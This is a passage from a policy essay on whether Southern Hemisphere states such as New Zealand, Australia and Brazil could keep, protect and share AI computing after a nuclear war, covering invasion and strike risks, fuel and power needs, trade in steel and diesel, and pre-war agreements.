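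An invasion looks much less likely. Preddey and colleagues thought there was little chance of anyone invading New Zealand for at least a decade. The likely invaders' ships needed diesel and could not land tanks or provide air cover, and Iran's forces had shown how quickly modern weapons deteriorate without foreign parts. They also thought nobody would want to invade, because New Zealand's only strategic material was grass. This assessment is partly out of date. China had no aircraft carriers in 1982 and now has three, so it would be more dangerous if it had stayed out of the war. A data centre that could train frontier models would also give other countries more reason to invade.

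A southern data centre would be difficult to capture, though. An invader would need the chips, the power station and the staff unharmed, and the defenders could wreck the servers in an afternoon. A foreign owner might take control more easily. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and some of it is in southern countries. If their headquarters survived and a cable still worked, they could lock the machines remotely or use them for American purposes. The host government could cut the cable, but then it would have to run the data centre without the owner's help.

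### Strikes on neutral countries

Pittock and colleagues thought a country at war might attack a neutral one to stop it from becoming powerful afterwards. In the last stage of a major war, they wrote, the two sides might try to cripple each other's recovery, and for the same reason might target "noncombatants who might be perceived as a post-war threat". They also thought one side might bomb Australia or South Africa to deny the other bases, factories and raw materials.

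Some planners' scenarios included bombs in the south. Pittock and colleagues list one, published in the journal Ambio in 1982, that puts 163 megatons on the Southern Hemisphere. That is only about 3% of the scenario's total explosive power, but it equals 1,630 bombs of 100 kilotons each. These scenarios do not show that any government planned to attack neutral countries to improve its own post-war position.

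The best-known plan to strike a bystander is the first unified American war plan, in force from 1961, which would have hit China along with the Soviet Union even in a war that China had not joined. David Shoup, the commander of the Marines, objected to killing hundreds of millions of Chinese in what might not be their war. China was then a Soviet ally, so the plan is weak evidence about how planners would treat Brazil or New Zealand. In a 1974 directive, Nixon told planners to destroy what the enemy would need to recover early as a major power, but he referred only to the enemy.

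Other plans may exist. The National Security Archive, which has published many documents from the Nixon years, reports that details such as targets and weapon assignments have stayed secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) calls targeting one of the most closely held secrets of nuclear-armed states.

In *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), the Australian scientist Brian Martin doubted that anyone would bomb cities all over the world. He wrote that doing so "makes no military sense", because planners would use many of their weapons on military targets, and he knew of no plans to bomb the largest cities of India, Southeast Asia and China systematically. His argument is a good reason to doubt mass attacks on neutral populations, but a weaker reason to doubt a single strike on a data centre, which would need only one weapon and could have a clear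 purpose.

Arsenals have also shrunk. Pittock and colleagues' illustrative war uses 12,600 warheads, while the largest war that the National Academies proposed for future studies has 2,000 detonations. A government with fewer warheads has less reason to use them on neutral countries. Attacks on Brazil or New Zealand for this purpose therefore seem unlikely in 2026, when neither has enough AI computing to seem threatening. The danger would grow if a southern country hosted one of the world's largest AI sites, especially if leaders in Washington, Beijing or Moscow believed that AI would determine which country recovered first.

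### Whether a struggling government would want AI

A government that could lead in AI might have more urgent priorities. Rethinking Security's *Resilience and resistance* (2024), drawing on Wren Green's work on New Zealand, predicts that local factories would take many years to start producing farm equipment, energy facilities and computers. Engineers who could run a data centre could also help build those factories.

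An AI site would need only a small share of a country's fuel. A site with 1,000 AI chips uses about 1.5 megawatts, and would need no diesel if it ran on hydropower. If it ran entirely on diesel generators, it would burn roughly 10,000 litres a day. New Zealand normally uses 11 million litres a day, so even if the country cut its consumption to a tenth, the site would take a little under 1% of the total. The AI would make up for this if it helped the country save 1% of its diesel, perhaps by planning truck routes or telling mechanics how to keep old engines running.

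A model could also help nurses treat patients without a specialist. Such benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them in a country without trade, which might have a good plan for repairing a pump but lack the replacement bearing.

The case for running existing models is strong, the case for adapting them is fairly good, and the case for training a frontier model is much weaker. Training one could take hundreds of experienced engineers, and farmers and doctors might hardly notice the difference between it and a saved open-weight model. A government would be more likely to try if it expected AI to do scientific research that the country could no longer do, such as finding a way to make a drug that was no longer available.

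A southern state might also develop AI for political reasons. Martin expected authoritarian civilian or military governments to take control in countries that a nuclear war had left relatively unharmed, including Australia. Such a government might want AI to watch its citizens or plan military operations, even if AI did little to improve the harvest. It could also order engineers to work on AI even if they would rather repair water plants.

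### Rushing for AI or fearing it

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about how rapid progress in AI could lead to war, did not think a nuclear war would stop dangerous AI. He expected most people and most technology to survive, and the surviving powers to be more fearful and hostile. They would have more reason to rush for powerful AI and would be less careful.

A reader replied that people rebuilding after a catastrophe might fear dangerous technology and try hard to avoid another disaster. Cotton-Barratt found this plausible if the disaster looked like an accident, but less so after a nuclear war. He thought it somewhat more likely that the survivors would set up a genuine world government to prevent another war. Neither claimed to be confident.

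The history of nuclear weapons supports both views. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb, and an American proposal for international control of atomic energy failed. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 prompted Latin American governments to ban nuclear weapons through the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The Soviet Union had a powerful rival and the Latin American countries did not, which may explain much of the difference.

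If the same pattern held for AI, a southern state would rush if it feared that China or a recovering United States would get ahead. If nobody else was close, it could be cautious, and might use its lead only to keep its hospitals and power stations working. If people believed that a race for AI had caused the war, public opposition might make it hard for a government to build a larger model even when it had the chips.

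### What southern countries could trade

Southern states would have useful things to exchange, and distance would not prevent trade if they had ships, crews and people who could repair the engines. A cargo ship travelling slowly from Auckland to Valparaíso in Chile would take about 18 days and burn around 400,000 litres of fuel, which is less than New Zealand normally uses in an hour.

| | Could supply | Would need |
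|---|---|---|
| Australia | wheat, coal, AI chips | diesel, magnetic steel for transformers |
| New Zealand | dairy products | diesel, machine parts |
| Brazil | diesel, motors, magnetic steel | food in a severe nuclear winter |
| Argentina | grain, control-system engineers | transformers, electronics |

The best trade would be in small quantities of goods that the buyer could not make. Feeding the 77 million Brazilians who might have no food would take about 18 million tonnes of wheat a year, or over 300 large shiploads, so neighbouring Argentina would be a much better supplier than Australia. But one ship could carry 30,000 tonnes of Brazilian magnetic steel to Australia, enough for about 200 large transformers. Those transformers might keep Australian data centres running longer than any number of spare chips would.

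Pooling chips would help less. If Brazil sent its estimated 47,000 AI chips to Australia, Australia's stock would almost double on the low estimate but grow by only about a sixth on the middle one. Brazil would give up its own AI industry in exchange for a share in a distant project.

Sharing models makes more sense, because they are easy to copy. Australia could train a model with help from Brazilian engineers and give every partner the finished weights on a disk. To prevent cheating, Australia could hand over a copy of the unfinished model each month in return for Brazilian steel or diesel. Google and Chile have planned a submarine cable from Valparaíso to Sydney, which would let South American researchers work on Australian machines without routing their connection through the United States.

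### Agreements before a war

Preddey and colleagues proposed a modest basic economy for New Zealand that could supply its own food, fuel and spare parts, with a richer trading economy on top that the country could do without. They wanted Australia and New Zealand to develop their economies so that each could support the other. The same approach would suit AI, with a few self-sufficient sites running the essential services and larger foreign-owned sites doing the commercial work.

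In October 2025 New Zealand and Singapore finished negotiating an agreement to keep essential goods moving between them during a crisis. A similar agreement among Australia, New Zealand, Brazil, Argentina and Chile could cover diesel, transformers and server parts. No court could enforce it after a nuclear war, and governments easily break such promises when their own people are short, as Argentina did when it cut gas exports in the past.

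An agreement that covered only AI models would miss most of what keeps them running. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy and regulatory documents and found that governments tend to focus on the finished product, such as a language model, and often leave out the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind it. For southern states after a war, the agreement would also have to list cooling pumps, transformer steel and the names of people who can repair the equipment.

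Partners could therefore agree to buy the same types of server, so that each could use the others' parts, and to store copies of the same open-weight models. They could practise running a shared site for a week with every connection to the Northern Hemisphere switched off. None of this would cost much compared with a new data centre.

Southern states could also promise in advance to share useful models with northern survivors. A government in Washington or Beijing might be less tempted to attack a southern data centre if it expected medical and engineering help from the centre. The promise would be more convincing if engineers from several countries, including northern ones, already worked at the site and had their own copies of the weights.
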